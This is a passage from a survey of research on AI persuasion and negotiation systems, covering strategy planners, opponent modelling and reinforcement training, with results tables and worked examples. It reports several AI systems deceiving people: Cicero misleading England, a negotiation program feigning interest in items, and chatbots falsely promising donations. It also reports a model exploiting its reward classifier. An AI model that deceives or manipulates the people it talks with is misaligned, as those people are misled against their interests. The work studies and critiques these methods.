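Deng and colleagues moved the imagined conversations into training. Their planner, PPDPP, is a small language model, RoBERTa, that reads the conversation and picks one act from a fixed set, which has 11 acts for haggling. A fixed table turns the act into an instruction, and a large model follows it to write the reply. RoBERTa first learns from dialogues in which annotators have labelled the acts. Then two large models play persuader and counterpart while a third judges several times whether the persuader has reached its goal. The average of these judgements is the reward for the final turn, and each earlier turn gets a reward of −0.1. Training raises the probability of acts that led to high rewards.

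Once trained, PPDPP runs without the judge or any search, so it is fast. However, it learns about people from labelled dialogues and a simulated counterpart, and it chooses from a fixed set of acts. TRIP, a later planner, keeps this design but trains against more varied simulated counterparts.

### Strategies induced from dialogues

ProCoT, GDP-Zero and PPDPP choose from handwritten lists of moves. PRINCIPLES, which Namyoung Kim and colleagues presented in 2025, has a language model write its own advice after simulated conversations. Each piece of advice describes a situation, what to do, what to avoid and why. One principle is to respond to good news by asking about the highlight of the listener's day instead of abruptly changing the subject.

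In *METRO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that such advice covers only one turn at a time. Their system extracts single moves and longer plans from the human transcripts in PersuasionForGood and CraigslistBargain. A language model labels each of the persuader's moves and judges from the listener's reaction whether it worked. The model then writes a short rule, such as to offer immediate pickup when a seller signals that the price is firm, or not to repeat a lower price without offering something new.

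METRO next sorts similar moments from different conversations into groups, 150 for charity and 80 for haggling. Each group becomes the root of a tree whose branches are the sequences of moves that followed, and the trees together form a "strategy forest". METRO ranks the branches by combining the results they led to with the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of their success rate. This estimate is 0.34 for a branch that succeeded in both of its 2 appearances and 0.67 for one that succeeded in 40 of 50. The second ranks higher because two successes could easily be luck.

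During a conversation, METRO finds the tree whose root is most similar to the current moment. It retrieves five short rules and the best long branch, and a language model adapts them to the situation before writing the reply. This takes one extra model call per turn, and the whole forest fits in about 25 megabytes.

Yang and colleagues compared the planners with GPT-3.5 writing the replies, an old model by 2026. In haggling, the persuader was the buyer.

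| Planner | Donations, simulated | Deals, simulated | Sale-to-list ratio, simulated | Donations, people | Deals, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 62% | 18.5% | 0.154 | 33% | 28% |
| ProCoT | 68% | 31.5% | 0.186 | 53% | 33% |
| GDP-Zero | 66% | 49.5% | 0.125 | 60% | 45% |
| PPDPP | 73% | 25% | 0.150 | 63% | 38% |
| PRINCIPLES | 77% | 48.5% | 0.149 | 60% | 47% |
| METRO | 78% | 57.5% | 0.189 | 66% | 48% |

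The planners that close more deals seem to do so partly by paying more. Leaving out failed talks, which count as zero, the plain prompt's few simulated deals were on average 83 per cent of the way to the buyer's target, compared with 33 per cent for METRO's and 25 per cent for GDP-Zero's. Some of this gap may arise because the plain prompt reached deals only with the easiest sellers.

The human participants were five volunteers from the researchers' own group and their academic colleagues. In each task, each volunteer held twelve conversations with every system, for a total of 60 per system, so METRO's lead over PRINCIPLES in haggling was one deal.

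The "expert" transcripts also limit METRO, because the forest can pass on a good negotiator's foresight only if they contain it. Paid online workers produced them, so they are less expert than the name suggests, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. METRO closed 44 per cent of deals when its only source was 500 of the better haggling dialogues, 31.5 per cent with 500 poor ones, and 50 per cent with 500 written by GPT-5. In haggling, it even did better without its long branches, because the human sequences were so repetitive.

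### Borrowing from psychology and behavioural economics

*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) expanded PersuasionForGood's ten strategies to 31. The additions include scarcity, time pressure, reciprocity (giving something first) and door-in-the-face (making a large request that the listener will refuse, then a smaller one). GPT-4o, prompted with ProCoT, chose among the strategies as it tried to persuade 300 simulated people to donate. GPT-4o also played these people, using profiles from PersuasionForGood's participants. An attempt counted as a success only if the simulated person explicitly decided to donate within ten turns.

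| Initial attitude to donating | Ten strategies, Japanese | 31 strategies, Japanese | Ten strategies, English | 31 strategies, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 83% | 51% | 60% |
| Reluctant | 64% | 81% | 25% | 40% |
| Explicitly unwilling | 34% | 50% | 10% | 23% |

The longer list, which here includes a description of each strategy, helped most with people who did not want to donate. Almost everyone who was keen from the start donated whichever list the persuader used. In Japanese, a persuader with no list persuaded only 8 per cent of those who were explicitly unwilling. The same profiles were much easier to persuade in Japanese, and this large gap between languages is a reason for caution about the simulation.

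It is also unclear whether the new strategies caused the gain. In the Japanese dialogues, the original ten strategies already covered at least 88 per cent of the moves, and emotion appeals and foot-in-the-door alone made up almost half. Time pressure accounted for under 2 per cent. The longer list may have helped by changing how the model used familiar moves.

Human annotators who read pairs of dialogues preferred those from the longer list 72.5 per cent of the time and those from the shorter list 18.7 per cent. But in 1,000 scenarios from other areas of life, where another language model judged single replies, the model preferred replies from the longer list 35 per cent of the time and those from the shorter list 26 per cent, with the rest tied. On the opening turn, it preferred the shorter list's replies more often. The longer list's opening replies usually contained a question, sometimes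 about something the persuader already knew.

A message can match its strategy's label and still fail to persuade. In one dialogue, a simulated person said they were managing their money carefully and could not consider a donation. When the persuader later asked them to imagine their one dollar bringing hope to a child affected by war, they replied that they still couldn't afford it. Nozue and colleagues see success in persuading unwilling people as a reason for strict oversight, not as an unconditional achievement.

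### Putting the move into words

A generator also has to answer what the other person has just said. In *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022) built a charity persuader called RAP that splits each reply in two. The first part responds to the listener, using one module for factual questions and another, the chatbot Blender Bot 2.0, for social remarks. The second part makes the next persuasive move on a fixed agenda, which starts with a greeting, moves through various appeals to the request, and ends with a goodbye.

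A language model called BART writes the persuasive part. It receives the conversation, the previous act and the planned act, and during training it is penalised whenever a classifier classifies its sentence as not matching the plan. The match rate was at most 30 per cent without the penalty and reached 62 per cent with it. The classifier makes many errors, so the true rate is uncertain.

When the listener asks a factual question, RAP finds the question closest in meaning from earlier PersuasionForGood conversations and reuses an answer from those conversations. This makes its answers consistent, but they come from what paid workers told each other, and RAP does not check them against the charity's records.

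Chen and colleagues had 108 students talk either to RAP or to BART alone. Students rated RAP as more competent (3.00 against 2.53 out of 5) and wrote longer replies to it. RAP did not score significantly higher on persuasiveness (2.72 against 2.63) or on whether the chatbot had increased students' intention to donate (3.19 against 3.00). BART alone often failed to answer questions. When one student asked who had founded the charity, it replied that Save the Children is an international organisation.

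RAP failed in a similar way when a student brought up the war in Ukraine. Blender Bot produced nothing that passed its safety filter. BART, whose training data did not mention Ukraine, generated text about conflicts in other countries and a promise to donate.

That promise was false, since the program has no money, but the generator had followed its instructions, because self-modelling is on PersuasionForGood's list of strategies. A human persuader can truthfully promise a gift or tell a personal story. A program that uses the same strategies will usually have to lie, and better control over its wording makes it do so more reliably. BART alone told one student that it had a great story about helping a child in need. The problem persists in later work. In an example conversation from *METRO*, the program tells a volunteer that it has "been involved in supporting Save the Children". Checking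 facts about the charity would not catch such claims, because they are about the speaker.

Repetition also remains a problem with fluent models. The annotators in Nozue and colleagues' study complained of similar expressions throughout a dialogue, and *METRO*'s volunteers found that most of the other systems kept making formulaic requests for donations. In each case the sentences were grammatical, but the planner kept choosing the same few moves.

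### Cicero: messages tied to a computed plan

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate non-binding agreements in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), a research team at Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays the game in written English.

Cicero first predicts what each player will do from the board and the messages so far. A planning algorithm then looks for moves that are likely to lead to a good result but stay close to how humans play, because a plan is useless if no human partner would go along with it. The algorithm's result is used to set an "intent", which consists of the moves Cicero plans for itself and those it seeks from the player it is writing to. A language model trained on human games writes a message to fit the intent, and filters remove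 messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would reveal too much. An intent specifies actual moves on the board, whereas the earlier planner by He and colleagues passed on only a single act and a price.

Over 40 online games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents wanted to win, but its score depended on both its tactics and its dialogue. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues studied further games and credited Cicero's victories mainly to its strategy. They found it weaker than people at persuasion and deception.

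Meta's team described Cicero as largely honest because the program tied its messages to the moves it was planning at the time. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024). In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England had been fooled.

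Cicero recalculates its plan throughout the game and is not bound by earlier promises, so a message can fit the plan when Cicero sends it and turn out false by the time the players move. That could explain many broken promises, but Park and colleagues argue that it does not explain this one, because Cicero made the arrangement with Germany first. The rules of Diplomacy allow players to lie, which matters when judging whether Cicero did anything wrong. Cicero still deceived England by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which does not depend on intention.

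## Inferring what the counterpart wants and will accept

To choose well between a counter-offer and an emotional appeal, a planner has to predict roughly how the counterpart will react. In a cooperative task the system can ask, but a counterpart with opposed goals may not answer candidly. A buyer who reveals the most she would pay is likely to end up paying it, and someone who does not want to donate may give a polite excuse instead of the real objection. The system therefore has to estimate the counterpart's limits, objections and next reply from indirect evidence. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend theory of mind.

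### What two refusals tell a seller

Suppose the seller of the bicycle, who will take no less than 120, thinks the buyer's reservation price is equally likely to be 135, 145 or 160. The seller asks for 150, then 140, and the buyer refuses both.

A buyer always refuses a price above her limit. She may also refuse a price she could accept, hoping for a better one, and the seller guesses that she does this half the time. After a refusal, the seller uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible limit. The seller multiplies each probability by the chance that a buyer with that limit would have refused, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

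| Buyer's limit | At the start | Chance of refusing 150 | After the first refusal | Chance of refusing 140 | After the second refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 33% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| 145 | 33% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 29% |
| 160 | 33% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 14% |

The seller's average estimate of the buyer's limit falls from about 147 to 144 and then 141, and the best offer changes too. Suppose the seller can make one final offer, which the buyer will accept if it is within her limit. Before any refusals, the best offer was 145, because a two-in-three chance of gaining 25 is worth 16.7 on average, while asking for 135 gains a certain 15. After two refusals, the chance that she can pay 145 is only 43 per cent, so that offer is worth 10.7 on average and the seller should ask for 135.

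What the seller can infer from the refusals depends on its guess about how often buyers bluff. If buyers never bluffed, the second refusal would prove that the limit was 135. If every buyer refused the first two offers regardless of price, the seller would learn nothing from the refusals. If this buyer's limit is really 160, her refusals have misled the seller into letting her have the bicycle for 135, when she would still have gained by buying it at 150.

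### Predicting objections

A dispute over an opinion has no reservation price, but people have reasons for their opinions and hold some of them more firmly than others. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to estimate both the reasons and their strength. The persuader argues for a claim with another language model that starts out opposed, and each side speaks three times. The researchers regularly ask the counterpart to rate the claim and its opposite from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree), because language models sometimes agree with both. They combine the ratings into one agreement score:

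*S* = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) ÷ 8

A counterpart that rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has a score of 0.25.

ToMAP adds three steps to the persuader's work:

1. The persuader's own model lists reasons for the opposite view, and the system keeps three. In one example, where the persuader argues against the office of US vice president, the reasons are that the vice president takes over if the president dies, breaks ties in the Senate, and represents the country abroad.
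2. A separate classifier reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the counterpart agrees with each reason. Here it predicts 7 out of 8 for the succession, 4 for the Senate and 8 for diplomacy.
3. The system puts the reasons and scores into the persuader's prompt. The persuader writes a private plan and then its argument, and in this case it could start with the Senate, where the counterpart seems least sure.

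Han and colleagues trained the classifier on recorded conversations in which they had asked the counterpart for its actual ratings. It chose the right one of five levels 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4o with a prompt and 20 per cent for guessing. (GAIA, a persuader trained against a program that resists it, relies on a prompt for its reasoning about the other side.)

The persuader then learns by reinforcement. The reward for an argument is the actual change in the counterpart's score, divided by the largest rise still possible. Moving the score from 0.25 to 0.50 gives a reward of 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33, while moving it from 0.75 to 0.875 gives 0.125 ÷ 0.25 = 0.50, so a smaller rise can bring a larger reward when the score is already high. Smaller terms penalise repetition and excessive length. The predictions affect the reward only through the arguments they lead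 to.

The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, for a persuader built on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The persuader trained only against the counterpart in the first column, a larger version of Qwen2.5.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Trained without predictions | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
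| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 11.9 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 17.0 |

On average, ToMAP clearly beat GPT-4o but barely beat the other two large models. Its advantage was greatest against the counterpart that both it and its classifier had been trained on. When the counterpart was Llama 3.1, the same training without predictions worked better. A second version of ToMAP, built on Llama 3.2, achieved an average rise of 24.4 points, compared with 21.8 for training without predictions.

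The predictions helped the small model only after it had trained with them. Adding them to the untrained model's prompt changed its result against Qwen2.5 from 8.4 to 8.2. A persuader trained with the list of objections but no agreement scores reached only 11.9, less than one trained with neither. With the counterpart's true ratings in place of the predictions, it reached 19.4, hardly more than ToMAP's 19.2. A rough idea of which objections are weak therefore seems nearly as useful as an exact one, at least for a model of this size.

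All these counterparts were programs. Human readers of 100 conversations correctly identified the counterpart's final rating 78 per cent of the time, so the ratings fit what the counterpart had said, but this is not evidence that the same arguments would persuade a person.

### Reading someone who wavers

In *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well general-purpose models track what each person in a persuasive conversation wants, believes and intends. They turned 525 dialogues written by language models into multiple-choice questions. In one dialogue, Bob wants Alice to tour a botanical garden with him, but she wants to go shopping. He says the flowers are rare, and she replies that this sounds interesting but may not be worth giving up shopping for. When he mentions the expert guides, she is intrigued but still wants to shop. After each turn, the model has to say how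 likely Alice is to join the tour, what each of them believes about the other's attitude, and what they intend by their remarks. It also has to predict Bob's next strategy (suggesting that they shop afterwards) and judge whether a strategy is effective.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the persuader wants | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Whether the counterpart is likely to agree | 33% | 50% | 85% |
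| What the persuader believes about the counterpart's attitude | 25% | 89% | 92% |
| What the persuader intends by a remark | 17% | 46% | 78% |
| Which strategy comes next | 25% | 73% | 87% |
| Whether a strategy is effective | 50% | 98% | 98% |

The persuader's desire is easy to identify because it stays the same throughout the dialogue. The counterpart's desire changes, and the models made most of their mistakes about it in the middle, when the counterpart had stopped refusing but had not yet agreed. That is also when a persuader most needs to know whether the person is likely to agree. GPT-4o answered every question about the counterpart's desire correctly in 19 per cent of dialogues, compared with 61 per cent for people. Telling it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on single questions from 50 to 69 per cent but lowered the share of dialogues it got completely right to 7 per cent.

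Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4o did worst on questions about the counterpart's desire and the persuader's intention, the two kinds that Yu and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to label. The three graduate students who provided the human scores also did worst on these questions. The eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and all of them answered as observers, without having to persuade Alice of anything.

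When the models misread a persuader's intention, they tended to answer that the persuader was offering concessions, promises or benefits. Yu and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from training on human feedback, which favours politeness. Other researchers found something similar in models that negotiated for themselves.

### A debtor's hidden finances

A debt collector needs to know how much the debtor can afford. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test in which the collector sees the debt and how long it is overdue, while only the debtor sees their own assets, income and expenses. The researchers generated 975 artificial records from the patterns in a financial company's real ones and used 390 for testing. The two sides negotiate four terms:

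- a discount of up to 30 per cent
- an immediate payment of 5 to 50 per cent of the debt
- up to 14 days in which to make that payment
- 3 to 24 monthly instalments for the rest

A simple financial model then projects the debtor's position over two years. For one debtor, a six-month plan fails because it pushes assets below zero, a 12-month plan works, and an 18-month plan also works but delays recovery unnecessarily. The collector has to find the 12-month plan without seeing the debtor's accounts.

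Wang and colleagues use 13 measures. Two cover the quality of the conversation, five cover how much of the debt the creditor recovers and how fast, and three cover the debtor's financial health. The other three are a creditor index, a debtor index and an index that combines the two.

Wang and colleagues tested 14 language models, which conceded more to debtors than the two finance professionals who served as the human baseline. The professionals' deals recovered 98.5 per cent of the debt, and the models' deals between 87 and 96 per cent. The professionals recovered the first quarter of the debt in 17 days on average, while most models took 27 days or more. Even so, 12 of the 14 models left debtors in worse financial health than the professionals did. The models did not fit their concessions to the debtor's situation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models put too much weight on harmony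 and agreement, though they did not test this explanation.

Their remedy, MADeN, adds two agents to the one that talks to the debtor. After the debtor has explained the problem, a planning agent assigns the debtor to one of four groups, each with its own strategy and range of acceptable terms. A judging agent then reviews each proposed move, and the talking agent revises it before the debtor sees it.

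| Collector | Creditor's index | Debtor's index | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.746 |
| With planning | 0.766 | 0.335 | 0.610 |
| With judging | 0.840 | 0.648 | 0.793 |
| With both (MADeN) | 0.847 | 0.706 | 0.814 |
| Professionals | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.840 |

MADeN closes most of the gap in the combined index by helping the creditor at some cost to the debtor. The combined index is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lower value, and the published figures fit only if the creditor's index counts four times as much as the debtor's. With equal weights, the improvement would shrink from 0.068 to about 0.015. MADeN thus seems mainly to have made the collector firmer, with less sign that it made the collector better at working out what each debtor could pay. The debtors were programs, but a separate field experiment tested debt calls on real borrowers.

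### Bargaining with a known yardstick

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, chose a bargaining problem for which economists have already worked out how rational parties would behave, whereas the debt study's only standard for good play was the work of two people. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is high (80 units) or low (40), and the seller considers the two equally likely. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each has a discount factor that both know. With a factor of 0.9, for example, each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent.

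The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever possible. In equilibrium, a seller who opens makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer refuses. The seller can therefore infer from a refusal that the buyer has low demand, and the two settle in the second round.

Liang and Xu ran 2,160 baseline negotiations, in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself. The models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and, leaving aside the cost of delay, achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. One reason is that sellers did not use their first offer to find out what kind of buyer they faced, opening instead with an average of 60.5 units, almost exactly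 midway between the two levels of demand.

The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions not to. This happened in 19.2 per cent of negotiations for the lowest tier, 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Two older models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all these deals.

More capable models thus created more value, but other choices had a larger effect on who got it:

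| What differed | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Patience set in the prompt | 40% with an impatient buyer, 71% with an impatient seller |
| Provider, with each model bargaining against itself | 40% OpenAI, 50% Google, 70% Alibaba |
| Which side had the stronger OpenAI model | 35% when the seller had it, 52% when the buyer did |
| Who made the first offer | 53% when the seller did, 54% when the buyer did |

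In Liang and Xu's analysis, buyer type, first proposer, patience and model tier together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation. The models responded to patience less than theory predicts. In equilibrium, the buyer would get about 13 per cent when less patient than the seller and 91 per cent when more patient. The differences between providers largely remained when the models could exchange only numerical offers, so persuasive wording cannot be the main cause of those differences.

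The models also did not have to infer patience, because the prompt stated it for both sides. The seller had to infer only the buyer's demand, which had little effect on how the two sides divided the gain.

### From a good estimate to a good move

A model could do poorly in these studies because it misjudged the other side or because it judged correctly but then chose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) distinguished these causes by examining the internals of three openly available models as they played games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The prompt gives the payoffs, but the model has to infer from past rounds how often the opponent picks each action.

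The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the hidden fact from the language model's internal activity just before it chooses. They call this estimate the model's internal belief. In four of five tests across three games, it was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked directly. A negotiating program's stated guess about a buyer's limit may therefore be less accurate than an estimate drawn from its internal activity.

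These internal beliefs became less reliable as a game went on. In the early rounds of the simplest game, they changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but later they changed too little. A seller with this weakness would underreact to a refusal late in a long negotiation.

The larger problem was turning beliefs into actions. In about 95 per cent of the simplest games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action given its own internal belief. For Llama 3.1, doing so would have achieved 96 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. Part of the cause was a preference for the letter A, unrelated to the payoffs. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed how the models played but did not consistently improve their play.

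The models were prompted to give only the chosen letter, which may put them at a disadvantage if they do better with written reasoning. The gap is also smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, for which Sobotka and colleagues could test only stated beliefs, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three, which is still far fewer than the possible moves in a real negotiation.

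Better inference does not automatically produce better moves. ToMAP's results also suggest this, since its predictions helped the small model only after it had been trained to use them. The bicycle seller also has to make an inference and then choose a move, and could calculate the 57 per cent correctly and still ask for 145.

Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), in *TradeWar*, tested TACTIC, an agent that explicitly uses its estimates of its counterparts to make decisions. In their simulation, six countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares without knowing one another's limits or how urgently the others need a deal. TACTIC keeps a profile of each counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability and readiness to concede. Fixed rules update the profile based on what the counterpart does, so a country that signs a deal and delivers too little loses trust even if its messages are friendly. The agent's planner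 then uses the profile to limit what it proposes.

An agent that was only told to reason step by step, including about the other side's incentives, reached agreement 75 per cent of the time and scored 57.1 on an index of its countries' economic health. TACTIC reached agreement 85 per cent of the time and scored 68.8. When Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's parts one at a time, the score rose from 51.6 to 55.3 with memory of past deals, to 59.0 with counterpart profiles, to 63.9 with planning, and to 68.8 with reflection on how earlier deals had turned out. The profiles might have contributed more or less if added in a different order. The same team designed the agent and the simulated economy. Every agent that used a language model ran on GPT-4o-mini, which had accepted loss-making contracts in 36 per cent of Liang and Xu's negotiations.

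## Training a persuader against a counterpart that resists

A program that imitates human negotiators learns the most typical reply at each point, but that reply may not get the best result. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead. The program needs a partner to practise on, and most later work differs mainly in the choice of partner.

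### Self-play over books, hats and balls

In Lewis and colleagues' game, two players split a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player's values for the items are private and add up to 10, and both players score 0 if they fail to agree. Paid workers played 5,808 games in writing, and a neural network learned to predict their messages.

The network produced fluent English but accepted offers too readily. One reason is that there are many more ways to word a counter-offer than an acceptance. The probability of countering is spread over all those wordings, so the single most likely message is often an acceptance.

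The researchers then had two copies of the network negotiate with each other, a method known as self-play. Only one copy kept learning, because when both did, their language drifted away from English. After each game, every word the learning copy had written received the credit

γ^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − *μ*)

where *r* is its score, *μ* is its average score so far, *T* − *t* is the distance from the end of the dialogue, and γ is 0.95. An above-average score made the words more likely in future, especially those near the end. The researchers also tested lookahead, in which the program drafts ten messages, imagines five endings for each, and sends the one with the best average score.

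| Program | Score against the fixed copy | Score against people | People's score | Games with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| Self-play | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| Lookahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

The two methods together raised the program's score against the fixed copy from 5.4 to 8.3. When it played people, however, it did no better overall than a program trained only by imitation. It earned more per completed deal (8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for imitation), but 43 per cent of its games ended without a deal. People often preferred to score nothing rather than give in to a partner that would not compromise.

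The program had learned the weaknesses of its training partner. Rephrasing the same demand every turn worked better on that partner than on people. The program also frustrated people by opening messages with "deal" and then making a counter-offer. It may have done this because people in the training data rarely kept bargaining after that word.

The program also learned to feign interest in things it did not want. In one game, only the two hats were worth anything to it, at 5 points each. It asked for everything except the ball, including four worthless books. When the person refused, it offered to take just the hats, and the person agreed. The program scored 10 and the person 6. Lewis and colleagues describe this as deception that nobody designed. One could also call it a high opening demand, since the program never said that it valued the books. But it lost no points by giving them up, and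 the reward counted only points.

### Learning without a practice partner

Shi and colleagues argued that a realistic simulated donor is as hard to build as the persuader itself. Their method, DialGAIL, therefore does without one. It takes a real conversation from PersuasionForGood, and at each of the persuader's turns the model writes ten candidate replies. These and the human's actual reply receive fixed rewards:

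- 10 for the human's reply
- 3 for a candidate that contains a persuasive strategy
- 2 for an acceptable candidate without one
- −2 for a candidate that repeats or contradicts something said earlier

The conversation then continues from the human's reply rather than the model's, so the training data never shows how anyone would react to what the model wrote. The model learns to write sentences that sound persuasive without any information about whether they persuade people.

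The finished system also filters out repetition and contradiction, then picks a reply with a classifier trained on one expert's choices in ten conversations. The researchers first tried using that classifier as a reward, but the model exploited it by repeating the same common sentences.

Each version talked to 50 online workers, who could donate part of their $2 pay. The original model raised $0.33 per person, and 50 per cent of people gave. Adding the filter and the expert's choices, which took the expert three hours, raised these figures to $0.62 and 72 per cent. With reinforcement learning added as well, they were $0.53 and 61 per cent, although people rated that version as slightly more persuasive. The difference between the last two versions could easily be chance with so few people.

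### A varied set of simulated people

Zhang and colleagues built 40 practice partners to train TRIP. They had found that PPDPP, which trains against a single simulated counterpart, performed very unevenly when the counterparts varied. It closed a deal with 76 per cent of simulated sellers who had an "open" personality but 31 per cent of "neurotic" ones. In haggling, its results began to fall after about 600 training conversations.

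In TRIP, GPT-3.5 plays each counterpart, with a personality, a decision-making style and a list of ways to resist, such as doubting the charity, pleading hardship or stalling. TRIP's planner also receives GPT-3.5's written guess about what the counterpart wants and will do next.

| Training | Deals | Donations |
|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 59% | 32% |
| TRIP | 69% | 55% |
| TRIP with one practice partner | 58% | 44% |
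| TRIP without the written guesses | 70% | 51% |

Variety mattered more than the guesses, which made almost no difference to the number of deals. The 300 simulated people in this test were created the same way as the 40 in training, so the results show that TRIP can cope with new personalities similar to those it trained on. TRIP also did better than PPDPP in a smaller test with 20 online workers.

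### GAIA: training both sides

TRIP's practice partners do not improve, so they challenge the persuader less as it gets better. In *Battling against Tough Resister*, Wang and colleagues present GAIA, which trains the resister too.

Before each move, a language model reasons about the resister in five steps, which the paper calls a Chain-of-Mind:

1. Analyse the conversation so far.
2. Infer the resister's state of mind.
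3. From that, infer the resister's emotion.
4. Predict what the resister will do next.
5. Infer the resister's goal in the conversation.

Like PPDPP, GAIA uses a RoBERTa planner to choose the strategy and a larger language model to put it into words. GAIA's planner also receives the emotion, the predicted action and the goal. The resister has its own planner, with strategies such as self-pity and hesitance, but does not use the five steps.

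GAIA draws its resisters from a pool. While a resister's planner learns from annotated dialogues, the researchers save versions that predict the annotated strategies with varying accuracy. They also give the resisters different personalities. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that a more varied pool raises the persuader's worst-case result, but they assume that this result rises in proportion to the pool's variety, which is nearly the same claim.

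#### The reward for one conversation

Suppose GAIA is the buyer in the earlier bicycle example, where the seller's limit is 120 and the buyer's is 160. Suppose also that each happens to aim for the other's limit, so the buyer's target is 120 and the seller's is 160. The last turn earns the sale-to-list ratio if there is a deal and −1 if there is none. Each earlier turn earns −0.1.

| Turn | Buyer | Seller | Reward | Total from this turn on |
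|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the brakes | Says they are new | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Offers 120 | Says money is tight | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Offers 125 | Stalls | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Offers 130 | Accepts | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The final reward is (130 − 160) ÷ (120 − 160) = 0.75, and the whole conversation earns 0.75 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The general formula is

*Rₜ* = Σ γ^(*T* − *t′*) *r*ₜ′, summed from turn *t* to the last turn *T*

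The example sets the discount factor γ to 1. It also uses the ratio from the paper's appendix, because the one in the main text would reward a buyer for paying more.

The game is zero-sum, so the seller's planner receives the same totals with the opposite sign. Both planners then learn by a method called REINFORCE:

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* *Rₜ* ∇log *π*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

Here *θ* stands for the planner's parameters, and *π*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) is the probability the planner gave its chosen strategy, *aₜ*, given the conversation so far, *sₜ*. The term with ∇ is the change in the parameters that would make that choice more likely, and *α* sets the step size. The paper prints a minus sign, but maximizing reward requires a plus sign. In the example, the buyer becomes more likely to repeat its moves and the seller less likely to stall in turn 3.

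#### When to stop

Two programs that keep adapting to each other may never settle down. GAIA therefore aims for an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own policy while the other side's stays the same. In an approximate one, neither can do better by more than a small amount, ε. If *V* is the persuader's expected total reward, *π* any persuader policy and *μ* any resister policy, then the pair (*π*\*, *μ*\*) qualifies when

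*V*(*π*, *μ*\*) − ε ≤ *V*(*π*\*, *μ*\*) ≤ *V*(*π*\*, *μ*) + ε

After each round of training, GAIA measures *V*, then trains only the persuader for a while, and then only the resister. Suppose *V* is 0.40 and ε is 0.05. If extra training lets the persuader raise *V* only to 0.43 and the resister lower it only to 0.37, training stops because both changes are smaller than ε. If the resister can lower *V* to 0.30, training continues.

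The definition covers every possible policy, but the test checks only the one that extra training happens to find for each side, so a planner stuck in a mediocre policy would also pass.

### GAIA's results

| Persuader | Deals | Sale-to-list ratio | Hateful stance changed | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.429 | 0.218 | 0.402 | 0.105 |
| PPDPP | 0.623 | 0.342 | 0.578 | 0.463 |
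| TRIP | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 0.528 |
| GAIA | 0.693 | 0.413 | 0.643 | 0.562 |

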